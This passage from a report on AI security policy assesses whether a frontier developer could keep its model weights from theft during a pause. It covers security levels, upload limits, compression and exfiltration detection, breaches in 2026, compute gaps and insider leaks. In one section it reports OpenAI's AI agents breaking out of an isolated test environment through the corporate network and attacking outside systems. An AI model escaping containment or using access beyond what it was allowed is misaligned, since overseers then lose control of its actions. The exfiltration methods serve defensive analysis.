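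Model weights can take up several terabytes, so they are slow to copy out if the developer limits upload speeds, as RAND proposed. A thief can shrink the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this problem, but still ranks strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences.

**Few people need direct access.** Almost everyone who uses a model, including most of the developer's own researchers, can do so without being able to copy it. The developer can let thousands of people send questions to the model while very few can reach the file, which answers part of the worry about systems with that many users. Brundage admits that some badly designed interfaces have let outsiders steal parts of models, but he thinks engineers can solve this.

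**Narrow protection has worked before.** Governments have kept nuclear weapons both ready for use and away from terrorists, although Brundage notes that this took billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years. Internet security depends on a small number of secret codes called private keys, and the organisations that hold the most valuable ones routinely keep them safe even though billions of people rely on them.

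Both comparisons have limits. A private key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, whereas a popular model has to run on thousands of chips. Stealing a warhead removes it from storage, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Nuclear know-how has also been stolen. Hetzner recounts that Soviet spies at the Los Alamos laboratory took secrets that helped their country build its own bomb quickly.

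**Developers can share the costs.** Governments could pay for research that no single company would fund, and developers could publish secure designs for others to use. Brundage gives priority to hardware that keeps a model encrypted even while it runs, but the versions available when he wrote did not work at the scale of a frontier model. He also wants free, well-documented software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to take it. Shared designs would make security less expensive for every developer, which would weaken the objection that a careful company would fall behind.

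In the system Brundage imagines, several people must approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only approved kinds of data, guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded teams repeatedly try to break in. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer can run such a system, and Brundage writes only that he hasn't yet seen an argument that it would be impossible.

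He concedes that most algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much to protect because they are so easy to pass on, though he thinks some are still worth guarding for a while. If he is right, the leader may be able to protect its current model, but is much less likely to stop a rival from learning how to build the next one.

### How long the defences have to last

Many of the sceptics' arguments are about keeping a secret indefinitely, but a developer that pauses needs to keep its weights safe only until the pause has served its purpose. The chance of success can depend heavily on how long that takes. The table shows this chance for different periods, based on three possible chances of keeping a model safe for two years and assuming a constant risk of theft.

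| Chance over two years | 14 days | Six months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 67% | Less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 84% | 3% |
| 80% | More than 99% | 95% | 33% |

The sceptics' case is much stronger against a long agreement that depends on secrecy than against a short pause. Even if the commenter is right that developers cannot meet Greenblatt's standard, a six-month pause could have a good chance of ending without a theft. A ten-year agreement that relied on keeping every model secret would probably fail even if developers met the lower end of the standard.

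*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a defence that works only for a limited time could still be useful. An intruder who controls a server that runs a model could hide parts of the weights in its answers to customers, for instance through the choice of words. The paper's detector reruns the model with the same question and random settings and checks whether the answer matches. Computers introduce small differences between runs even without tampering, so an intruder can still hide a little data among them.

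They estimate that for a one-terabyte model sending out a terabyte of data a day, the detector would lengthen an undetected theft from about one day to more than 200, which is longer than a six-month pause. They tested it on models of up to 30 billion weights, far smaller than the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples. It also covers only this one route, so a thief who stole a backup copy would avoid it.

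Rinberg and colleagues note that a model stolen this slowly may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. This is less likely during a pause, because the leader isn't building a better model.

The table is also too optimistic if spies are already inside. An intruder with access to the weights on the first day may need only hours to copy them, so shortening the pause from a year to six months would hardly help. The developer also has to protect the model from the day it finishes training, which may be months before the pause begins. A leader that wants to rely on a short pause has to look for existing intruders first, and can never be certain it has found them all.

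## How well developers are protected and how fast that can improve

A developer's chance of avoiding theft during a pause depends on its current defences and how quickly it can add to them. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this by, since no leading developer publicly stated where it stood on RAND's scale when Thiergart reviewed the matter in May 2025. The available figures come from estimates by people who know the industry and from some outside reviews that became known in December 2026.

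### Security levels since 2024

The oldest of these estimates comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team.

| Date | Source | Developers | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most AI laboratories | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most leading developers | Finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4, and some much lower |
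| December 2026 | Reviews reported by Faisal | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below SL3, which Anthropic disputes |

If these figures are right, leading developers have gained less than one level in almost three years. The comparison is rough, because Ladish and Thiergart were guessing about most of the industry and the reviews covered only two companies. But all three sources put the typical leading developer below SL4, the level meant to stop most standard operations by states.

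Progress has been slow despite hiring. Anthropic's security team grew from two people working part-time in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024. Ladish thinks software has become much safer since 2000, but that the best attackers have kept up. A developer therefore has to keep improving its defenses just to stay as secure as it was.

Some developers also still lacked basic protections. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes kept on researchers' own computers, including laptops. RAND's measures rule this out from SL2 upwards.

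### The break-in at OpenAI

On 25 July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got into OpenAI's private code. They made this public in September, and CBS News covered it soon afterwards in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. In *Hacking OpenAI*, the researchers (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describe how they reached the code less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw.

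They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to look for weaknesses in a component that handles uploaded images. Claude found that the forum software used an outdated copy. The component's maintainers had changed the faulty code the year before, but hadn't labelled the change as a security fix.

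This flaw gave the researchers control of the forum. A mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees who used the forum. These accounts let them use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had access to the company's internal code.

To prove this without learning any secrets, the researchers had an employee's Codex propose a harmless change to the code, then stopped. They thought a hostile intruder could have reached much more, because employees can also connect ChatGPT to their email and Slack, a messaging service. They reported getting into accounts and code, but not model weights.

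The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) describes an earlier breach that went about as far. In early 2023, a hacker read employees' discussions of OpenAI's technology but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Both cases suggest that intruders can reach a developer's know-how more easily than its model weights.

A system at RAND's SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals working for several months, whereas the Hacktron break-in took three people three days. Three days understates the work involved, because the researchers were unusually skilled and had been studying AI companies for some time. Even so, OpenAI's protection of its code appears to have been below SL3 that day, though its weights may have been much safer.

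OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers reported the problem. It later paid them $6,500 for finding the login flaw, but noted that its reward programme did not allow attacks on the forum. In November it raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). That is still little compared with the millions of dollars that Ladish says attackers spend developing new zero-days.

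OpenAI also hired Hacktron, which had gained access to its systems through a link to an outside service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that the two companies will examine links of this kind.

### Other intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's own models have also breached its defences. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, several of its AI agents worked together to exploit a flaw in Artifactory, another company's file-storage product that was part of the systems supporting OpenAI's hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

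The models that later attacked Hugging Face started in a test environment with no direct connection to the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that they hacked through OpenAI's corporate network until they found a connection. A thief who had broken into the same environment could have looked for the same way to get weights out, though these models weren't stealing weights.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the models' behaviour as unsafe. This suggests that the company watched its products more closely than its research systems, which is worrying because a developer's newest models are usually in research. OpenAI plans tighter limits on network access and on what running programs can reach, regular automated attacks on its own systems, and better monitoring.

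Suppliers can be a weak point too. Fortune reported that Mercor, a start-up that works with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major data breach in April 2026. Ladish describes how Chinese spies stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the project. AI developers also depend on many outside companies, and securing their own networks does little to protect secrets that a supplier holds.

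### The main defences for weights

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and programs read the weights, as RAND and Brundage both recommend. The developer also has to find and delete spare copies, including any on laptops. These steps take staff time and cause some inconvenience, but they don't require new technology.

Encryption protects a stored file, but chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can copy them at that point. *Confidential computing* prevents this with hardware that decrypts data only inside a protected area, which the rest of the server cannot read. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the most important areas of work in AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for guarding weights, which engineers still have to design, ranked eighth.

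A developer can also keep weights at a site with no route to the internet. OpenAI's test environment shows that removing the direct connection is not enough if the site still connects to an office network that is online. Full isolation has a commercial cost, and Thiergart considers it an open question whether a developer at SL5 could serve customers at all. During a pause, a developer might avoid this problem by isolating its newest model and continuing to sell an older one.

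### Limits on outgoing data

If a site must stay connected, the developer can limit how fast data leaves it. At 1.3 megabytes per second (about ten megabits), stealing a ten-terabyte file would take about 90 days. That is half of a six-month pause, and the developer would have that time to notice the theft.

In January 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reported that a thief could compress a model's weights at least 16-fold with little loss of quality. Stealing the ten-terabyte file would then take under six days. Stealing the two-terabyte model from the start of the report would take about 12 days instead of six months at the limit of one megabit per second.

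A faster theft is also less likely to be noticed. If the developer has, say, a 2 per cent chance of spotting the intruder each day, the thief has about a one in six chance of finishing a 90-day theft unseen, but a nearly nine in ten chance of finishing a six-day theft unseen.

The researchers tested this on small models. One with 1.5 billion weights lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a standard exam after being shrunk 16-fold. Frontier models are far larger, but the researchers found signs that larger models may be even easier to shrink. A cautious developer should therefore assume the result applies to its own models.

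To make the theft take 90 days again, the developer would have to lower its limit to about 80 kilobytes per second, and customers might notice. The paper assumes that a typical text-only user receives about ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A site could serve about 3.7 million such users at 1.3 megabytes per second, but only about 230,000 at 80 kilobytes per second. Images, speech and video would reduce these numbers much further. Such a strict limit is therefore more practical at a research site than at one that serves the public. It also would not stop someone from carrying the file out on a drive.

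The same researchers recommend adding a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets a developer recognise its own model after a theft. Watermarks are cheap and fairly hard to remove. But to check for one, the developer must obtain the suspected copy, which it probably couldn't do if a state were running the model in secret.

### How long SL5 would take

According to Ladish, RAND's work suggested that the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, or until 2029 counting from early 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart's task force of about 40 people from across the industry aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, by mid-2028. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one to two years. Dean's estimate, mentioned earlier, was 12 months.

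These figures differ partly because they describe different things. RAND's five years is an upper estimate for research, the task force's three years is a target, and Dean's 12 months is a forecast for a crash programme. The task force's target is for making SL5 available, and a developer would then need more time to install it. By any of these figures, a developer now at SL3 could not reach SL5 during a six-month pause.

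Ladish is partly optimistic because protecting weights, unlike making AI safe, requires no new fundamental science, so money and effort could speed this up. Thiergart thinks developers mainly have to make their systems much simpler, because every additional component gives attackers another way in. A pause might help with this, since a developer that isn't training new models can switch off some of its equipment and software.

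### What governments would have to supply

Ladish thinks companies have enough commercial reason to reach SL3, and in some cases SL4, but not SL5. Governments could pay for some of the work and also reward developers that reach SL4 or SL5. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations as rewards.

Governments also have knowledge and skills that developers can't easily buy. Intelligence agencies know more than companies do about how foreign spies operate, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the agencies share classified warnings with developers. Thiergart wants the agencies to test developers' systems by attacking them, because few private firms can imitate a leading state's attacks.

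Staff checks are another task that companies can't do well alone. The usual American security clearance excludes many foreign engineers and takes too long for the AI industry, according to Thiergart. Developers would need a faster system that is open to trustworthy foreigners but still finds people under pressure from another state, and nobody has built one yet.

*AI Security Priorities* ranks a national deterrence strategy as the most important area. Under this strategy, the government would warn other states that stealing or sabotaging critical AI systems would have consequences. This could help even a developer with weak defences, but only if someone noticed the theft and the government could identify the thief.

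Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and would gain from some of the paper's recommendations. This conflict of interest matters less for what the paper says about deterrence and classified intelligence, because Irregular sells neither.

### What security costs in research time

Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. If this slowed research by a third, the developer would lose four months of its lead each year, by the formula given at the start of the report. A nine-month lead would be gone in a little over two years, even if the developer never deliberately slowed down.

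At the 10 per cent loss of speed Aschenbrenner was willing to accept, the same developer would lose a little over one month a year. After five years of work on security, it would still have three months of its lead. Whether a developer can secure its models first without losing its lead therefore depends heavily on which of these guesses is closer.

Research would probably slow by less than a third, because a company can find some of the money for security outside its research budget. But some security measures would also slow research directly. Brundage and Thiergart both think that stopping researchers from sharing what they know, as secret government programmes often do, would reduce productivity too much. Brundage's approach of concentrating on the weights would avoid much of that loss.

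### How AI changes attack and defence

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, and in 2026 people have been finding them faster than the software's owners can fix them. One example is the component that let Hacktron into OpenAI's forum. The researchers also found it at Slack and Meta, in GitHub's product for companies, and in several common tools for building websites.

Discourse had a fix ready two days after Hacktron's report, but everyone who ran their own copy of the forum software still had to rebuild it. A developer can't remove a flaw like this from its systems until it knows which of them contain the faulty component.

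Defenders can use the same models as attackers. OpenAI announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to attack its systems and find weaknesses. OpenAI's cyber defence programme, Daybreak, offers $1 billion in credits to other defenders. Unlike most attackers, a developer can also search its own code directly and use its newest model before anyone else.

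This head start is short. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Attackers don't always have to wait that long, since Hacktron found some commercial models good enough.

Developers may also have to replace some of their encryption. In early December, three US government cybersecurity bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Developers use encryption to protect weights as they move between sites and to check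 who is logging in. Replacing it will take security engineers' time away from other defences.

AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when the target is the everyday software a developer's staff use, which comes from many suppliers and is slow to update. It may help defenders more on the few systems that hold the weights, if the developer keeps those systems simple enough to check thoroughly. This would widen the existing gap in protection between weights and know-how.

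### What defenders could do in six months

A pause would free engineers and computing power for security work, but the defences differ greatly in how long they take. This is a rough guide to what a developer at about SL3 might finish in six months:

| Defence | Chance of finishing it in six months |
|---|---|
| Deleting spare copies and cutting the number of people with access | Good, because it mainly needs staff time and new rules |
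| Strict limits on outgoing data | Good at research sites, poor at sites with many customers |
| Fixing the flaws that current AI models can find | Fair, but partly dependent on suppliers |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | Poor unless the developer already has suitable chips |
| Full SL5 | Very poor on all the estimates above |

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 supports the upper half of the table, because the company began imposing new security requirements on its research within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

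If a developer stops improving its models and others don't, open-weight models could match its models' hacking ability in four to seven months. Attackers could then find many of the flaws that the developer's own model can find today, so the developer has to find and fix them before then. If it kept training, it would have a better model for finding flaws but fewer engineers free to fix them.

The developer is therefore better off listing its security flaws before the pause and using the pause to fix them. Work on slower defences has to start even earlier. A developer with a nine-month lead that wants to reach SL5 would have to begin at least a few months before it pauses, even on Dean's optimistic estimate, and several years before on RAND's.

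## What a thief gains while the leader stands still

A short pause leaves too little time to build the strongest defences, so anyone considering one has to plan for the possibility that a model will be stolen. A stolen model soon goes out of date if the leader keeps working at full speed, but if the leader has stopped, it remains as good as anything the leader has.

The table shows where the leader stands six months after a rival steals its current model. The rival is seven months behind before the theft and works as fast as the leader.

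| What the rival does | If the leader works at full speed | If the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Steals nothing | 7 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| Steals the model and only runs it | 6 months ahead | Level |
| Steals the model and builds on it | Level | 6 months behind |

The thief saves the same amount of time in both columns. It gains seven months if it builds on the stolen model, but if it only runs the model, it ends up one month ahead of where it would have been, because by then its own models have nearly caught up with the stolen one. The theft is more serious during a pause because the leader has also given up six months of its lead.

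A theft is most likely to decide who ends up ahead when three conditions hold:

1. The stolen model can do AI research, so it helps the thief to build a better one.
2. The thief has enough compute to run many copies of the model and train a successor.
3. The slowdown is long compared with the rival's natural lag, which is how far behind it would be without stealing.

The third condition has an upper limit, because a rival will eventually overtake a leader that has stopped, even without stealing anything. Theft would only make this happen sooner.

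### Models that speed up AI research

The best evidence on the first condition comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

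The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Work with clear right answers may also be easier to speed up than the rest of AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

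*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. The data for public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise steady pace. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are getting better at research too.

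A stolen research model could help a thief even if the thief never trained it further. If the model doubled the speed of the thief's research, a thief seven months behind would catch up with the stolen model in three and a half months. The speedup would probably be smaller, because the thief already uses weaker models for research and may have fewer chips for experiments than the leader.

The first condition therefore already holds in part, and may soon hold more fully. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. A thief who waited until then would get a far more useful model than one who stole a model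 today.

### Chips for building on a stolen model

Stolen weights give a thief capable AI researchers but no chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay defending the group's *AI 2027* scenario, describes a model in which AI expands a developer's research talent a thousandfold. Each AI worker is as good as the best human researchers, but progress becomes only 25 times faster because the developer lacks the compute to test all their ideas.

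*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates how much a compute advantage speeds up research when both sides have equally good models, as they would after a theft. A leading American developer with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. By that estimate, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute.

The national gap is wider. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but many are less powerful types.

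A thief's speed depends on how much compute it can put into one project. Most Chinese developers have little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

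The Chinese government could narrow the gap by pooling chips. *Why America Wins*, which seems to date from 2025, assumed that China would put two-thirds of its compute into one national project, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute. China now has about 10 per cent of the world's compute, so two-thirds of that would give its project nearly 7 per cent. The American project would have two to three times as much and, by the square-root rule, work about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

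Smuggling makes these figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. But the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range China would have roughly 50 per cent more compute than the central estimate implies. Domestic production would not soon replace the smuggled chips, since the institute expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

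A leader can also keep buying chips while its research is on hold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of AI compute the world adds each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If most of that compute keeps going to American companies, the leader could resume work with a larger compute advantage than it had when it stopped, even if a thief had taken its best model.

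### How far behind the rivals are

Most recent estimates put Chinese and open-weight models three to nine months behind the leading American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

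Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ partly because they rely on different tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that US government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had estimated three to six months, and the model did worse in the government's private tests than in the company's own report. An estimated lag of three months may therefore be too short for Chinese models in general.

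Like the earlier estimate of the American lead, these figures leave out unreleased models. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says China may well have very good private models. If it does, its lag is shorter than it appears. But American developers also have private models that are better than their released ones, which would make the lag longer.

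Because of the acceleration at Anthropic, a lag measured in calendar months can also understate how much time a theft would save a rival. Most estimates count back to the date when the leader had a model as good as the rival's present one. If the leader has moved twice as fast since then and the rival still works at the old pace, a seven-month lag would take the rival 14 months to close, and a theft would save it all of that time. The difference would be smaller if the rival's research has sped up as well.

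### One theft at three different lags

The earlier example of a leader ten months from a dangerous level of capability, with three months in reserve, shows how these conditions interact. The rival's lag is the time it needs, at its own pace, to match the leader's current model. Three lags cover the plausible range: three months, close to Raschka's figure for Kimi; seven months, the average for Chinese models; and 18 months, the middle of the range that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure. For each lag, the table gives the leader's usable lead if the rival steals the leader's current model today and can build on it.

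| Rival's lag | Equally fast rival: without theft | Equally fast rival: with theft | Leader 1.9 times as fast: without theft | Leader 1.9 times as fast: with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | −3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | −3 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | 15 months | −3 months | 24 months | 6 months |

If the rival is equally fast, the theft again removes the whole lag from the usable lead, so the leader ends up in the same position however far ahead it was. Good security therefore matters most to a developer with a long lead. A leader three months ahead of an equally fast rival has no usable lead to protect.

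The leader keeps its advantage in compute after the theft. In the last column, the thief needs 19 months to do what the leader could do in ten, so the leader can still pause for six months and keep its reserve. This supports Parrack's view that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is compute. Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal it overnight. Based on the table, that seems to apply more to the lead in models than to the lead in chips.

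But the six-month figure is only as reliable as the estimate that the leader is 1.9 times as fast as the thief. If China pooled its chips and the leader were only 1.5 times as fast, the thief would need 15 months and the usable lead would fall to two months. A leader that paused for six months would then finish a month after the thief.

A theft also saves the rival less time the later it happens in a complete pause, because the rival keeps catching up. If the rival starts 18 months behind, a theft on the first day saves it 18 months, but a theft after 15 months saves only three. A late theft could still be serious, because it would erase what was left of the lead. If the leader continues at full speed instead, it keeps producing models that would save the same rival 18 months.

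### When a free model is nearly as good

A thief may have little reason to take these risks if it can download a model that is almost as good. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, a capability that might be good enough for a criminal gang.

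On this view, a thief who steals a model during a pause gains only its lead over the best open-weight model. If that lead is 93 days and open-weight developers keep up their pace, it disappears about three months into the pause, and for the rest of a six-month pause the stolen model would be no better than one anyone can download for free.

The difference is larger for some dangerous abilities. Barry puts GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In a British and American government test of cyberattack ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). An intelligence agency that wanted the most capable hacking model would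 still gain from stealing a closed one.

The argument fails most clearly for models that a developer uses only internally. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that these models would be the most valuable for China to steal, especially specialised models that do AI research. No free model of the same quality exists. If a developer's released model were three months ahead of the best free model, and its internal model were four months ahead of the released one, a rival would gain seven months by stealing the internal model, compared with three by stealing the released one.

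A pause for safety could widen this gap, because a developer worried about its newest model may decide not to release it, and a rival can then get the model only by stealing it. OpenAI cancelled one release over safety concerns in September 2026.

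## Whether a pause attracts theft and insider leaks

An unreleased model several months ahead of any freely available one is a tempting target for theft whether or not its developer has paused. A pause could make theft more likely, because thieves would have more time and some employees would have a grievance. It could also make theft less likely, because the developer would have more time to guard its models and less need to use them.

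### Why a paused leader may be a better target

Thieves who expect only one chance have a reason to wait for a better model, as the Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*. If a developer announces a six-month pause, thieves know it won't produce a better model before the pause ends, so they gain little by waiting. They can also take their time, because the model won't go out of date while they copy it.

If a company says it is pausing because its newest model is too dangerous to build on without more safety work, it also tells foreign governments that the model is powerful and roughly where to find it. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China was not yet spying on AI developers with full force because it hadn't grasped how much AI would matter. He expected it to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people once it did. A dramatic pause could help convince China of AI's importance.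 The effect may be smaller now than in 2024, when he wrote, since former officials told Congress in July 2026 that American AI companies were already prime targets.

Pausing in secret might not avoid this problem. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, describes how British and American physicists suddenly published much less about nuclear fission during the Second World War. A young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed the change and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. Soviet intelligence had already heard of the bomb project from spies in Britain, so the drop in publications did not reveal the secret by itself. But rivals watch AI developers closely, and would probably notice if a leading company stopped releasing models.

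### How the risk adds up over time

Suppose thieves have a 3 per cent chance of stealing the leader's best model each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The chance that nobody steals it in *n* months is 0.97<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.97<sup>n</sup>, or about 9 per cent over three months, 17 per cent over six, 31 per cent over a year and 52 per cent over two years. The 3 per cent is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure.

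A developer that keeps working faces the same monthly risk of theft as one that pauses. A pause raises the total risk because the developer has to protect its models for longer before it reaches its goal. The leader in the earlier examples needs ten months of work to reach a dangerous level of capability. The table shows the chance of at least one theft before it reaches that level if it pauses for six months first.

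| What the leader does | Monthly risk during the pause | Monthly risk while working | Total chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pause | – | 3% | 26% |
| Pauses, with no effect on the monthly risk | 3% | 3% | 39% |
| Pauses and attracts more thieves | 6% | 3% | 49% |
| Pauses and has better defences afterwards | 3% | 1% | 25% |
| Takes its models offline during the pause and has better defences afterwards | 1% | 1% | 15% |

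In this example, a pause lowers the total risk only if the leader is better protected when it resumes work. Cutting the later monthly risk from 3 to 1 per cent roughly makes up for the six extra months. The leader could do some of that security work without pausing, so only the additional improvement is a benefit of the pause. All thefts also count equally in the table, although a theft in the last month of work would yield a much more capable model than a theft during the pause.

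### Why the monthly risk may change

RAND estimates that a standard state operation takes about a year, so any extra attacks during a six-month pause would come mostly from insiders and from states that had already begun an operation. A two-year pause would give new operations time to succeed, and the monthly risk could rise in the second year.

A rival may become less interested in stealing the model during a pause, because theft saves it less time as it catches up. A rival that starts only a few months behind would soon have little reason to steal the model.

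Uncertainty about the monthly risk also affects the chance of a theft over a long period. If the developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, the average is still 3 per cent, but the chance of a theft over two years is about 46 per cent instead of 52. Over three months the difference is negligible. The lower figure should not reassure the developer much, because its true risk may be 5 per cent without its knowing, and its chance of a theft in two years would then be 71 per cent.

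### Money and job offers

Insiders already have legitimate access, so they can act within days of the announcement of a pause. A pause could strengthen some of their motives and weaken others.

Money was the main motive in the best-known AI theft case. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer in Thiergart's example, copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he was discussing a senior job with a young Chinese company at the time, and he later founded his own company in China. He told possible investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

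A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found only that he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding is appealing the rest of the conviction.

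The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, it went on for almost a year, and Ding could still download the files eight months later, shortly before he resigned. He received a mild punishment of one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By comparison, Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to a researcher who knew an American developer's secrets.

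Ding took know-how rather than model weights, and Google had not paused development. The case shows that a clumsy insider can succeed in ordinary times, but it does not show that a pause would create more such insiders. A pause might do so if it lowered the value of employees' shares, or if researchers expected their careers to stall and began talking to other companies.

American companies also accuse each other of taking secrets through the people they hire. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information with them. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports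 that a second version failed in June because asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal. Apple and OpenAI have also accused each other of stealing secrets, in a dispute over devices. OpenAI says Apple got some by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

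These suits are weak evidence about theft during a pause, because they concern know-how and hardware plans and because accusations between competitors may be false. At most, they suggest that a company would struggle to prove a leak if a pause led more of its staff to join rivals.

### Coercion and loyalty to another state

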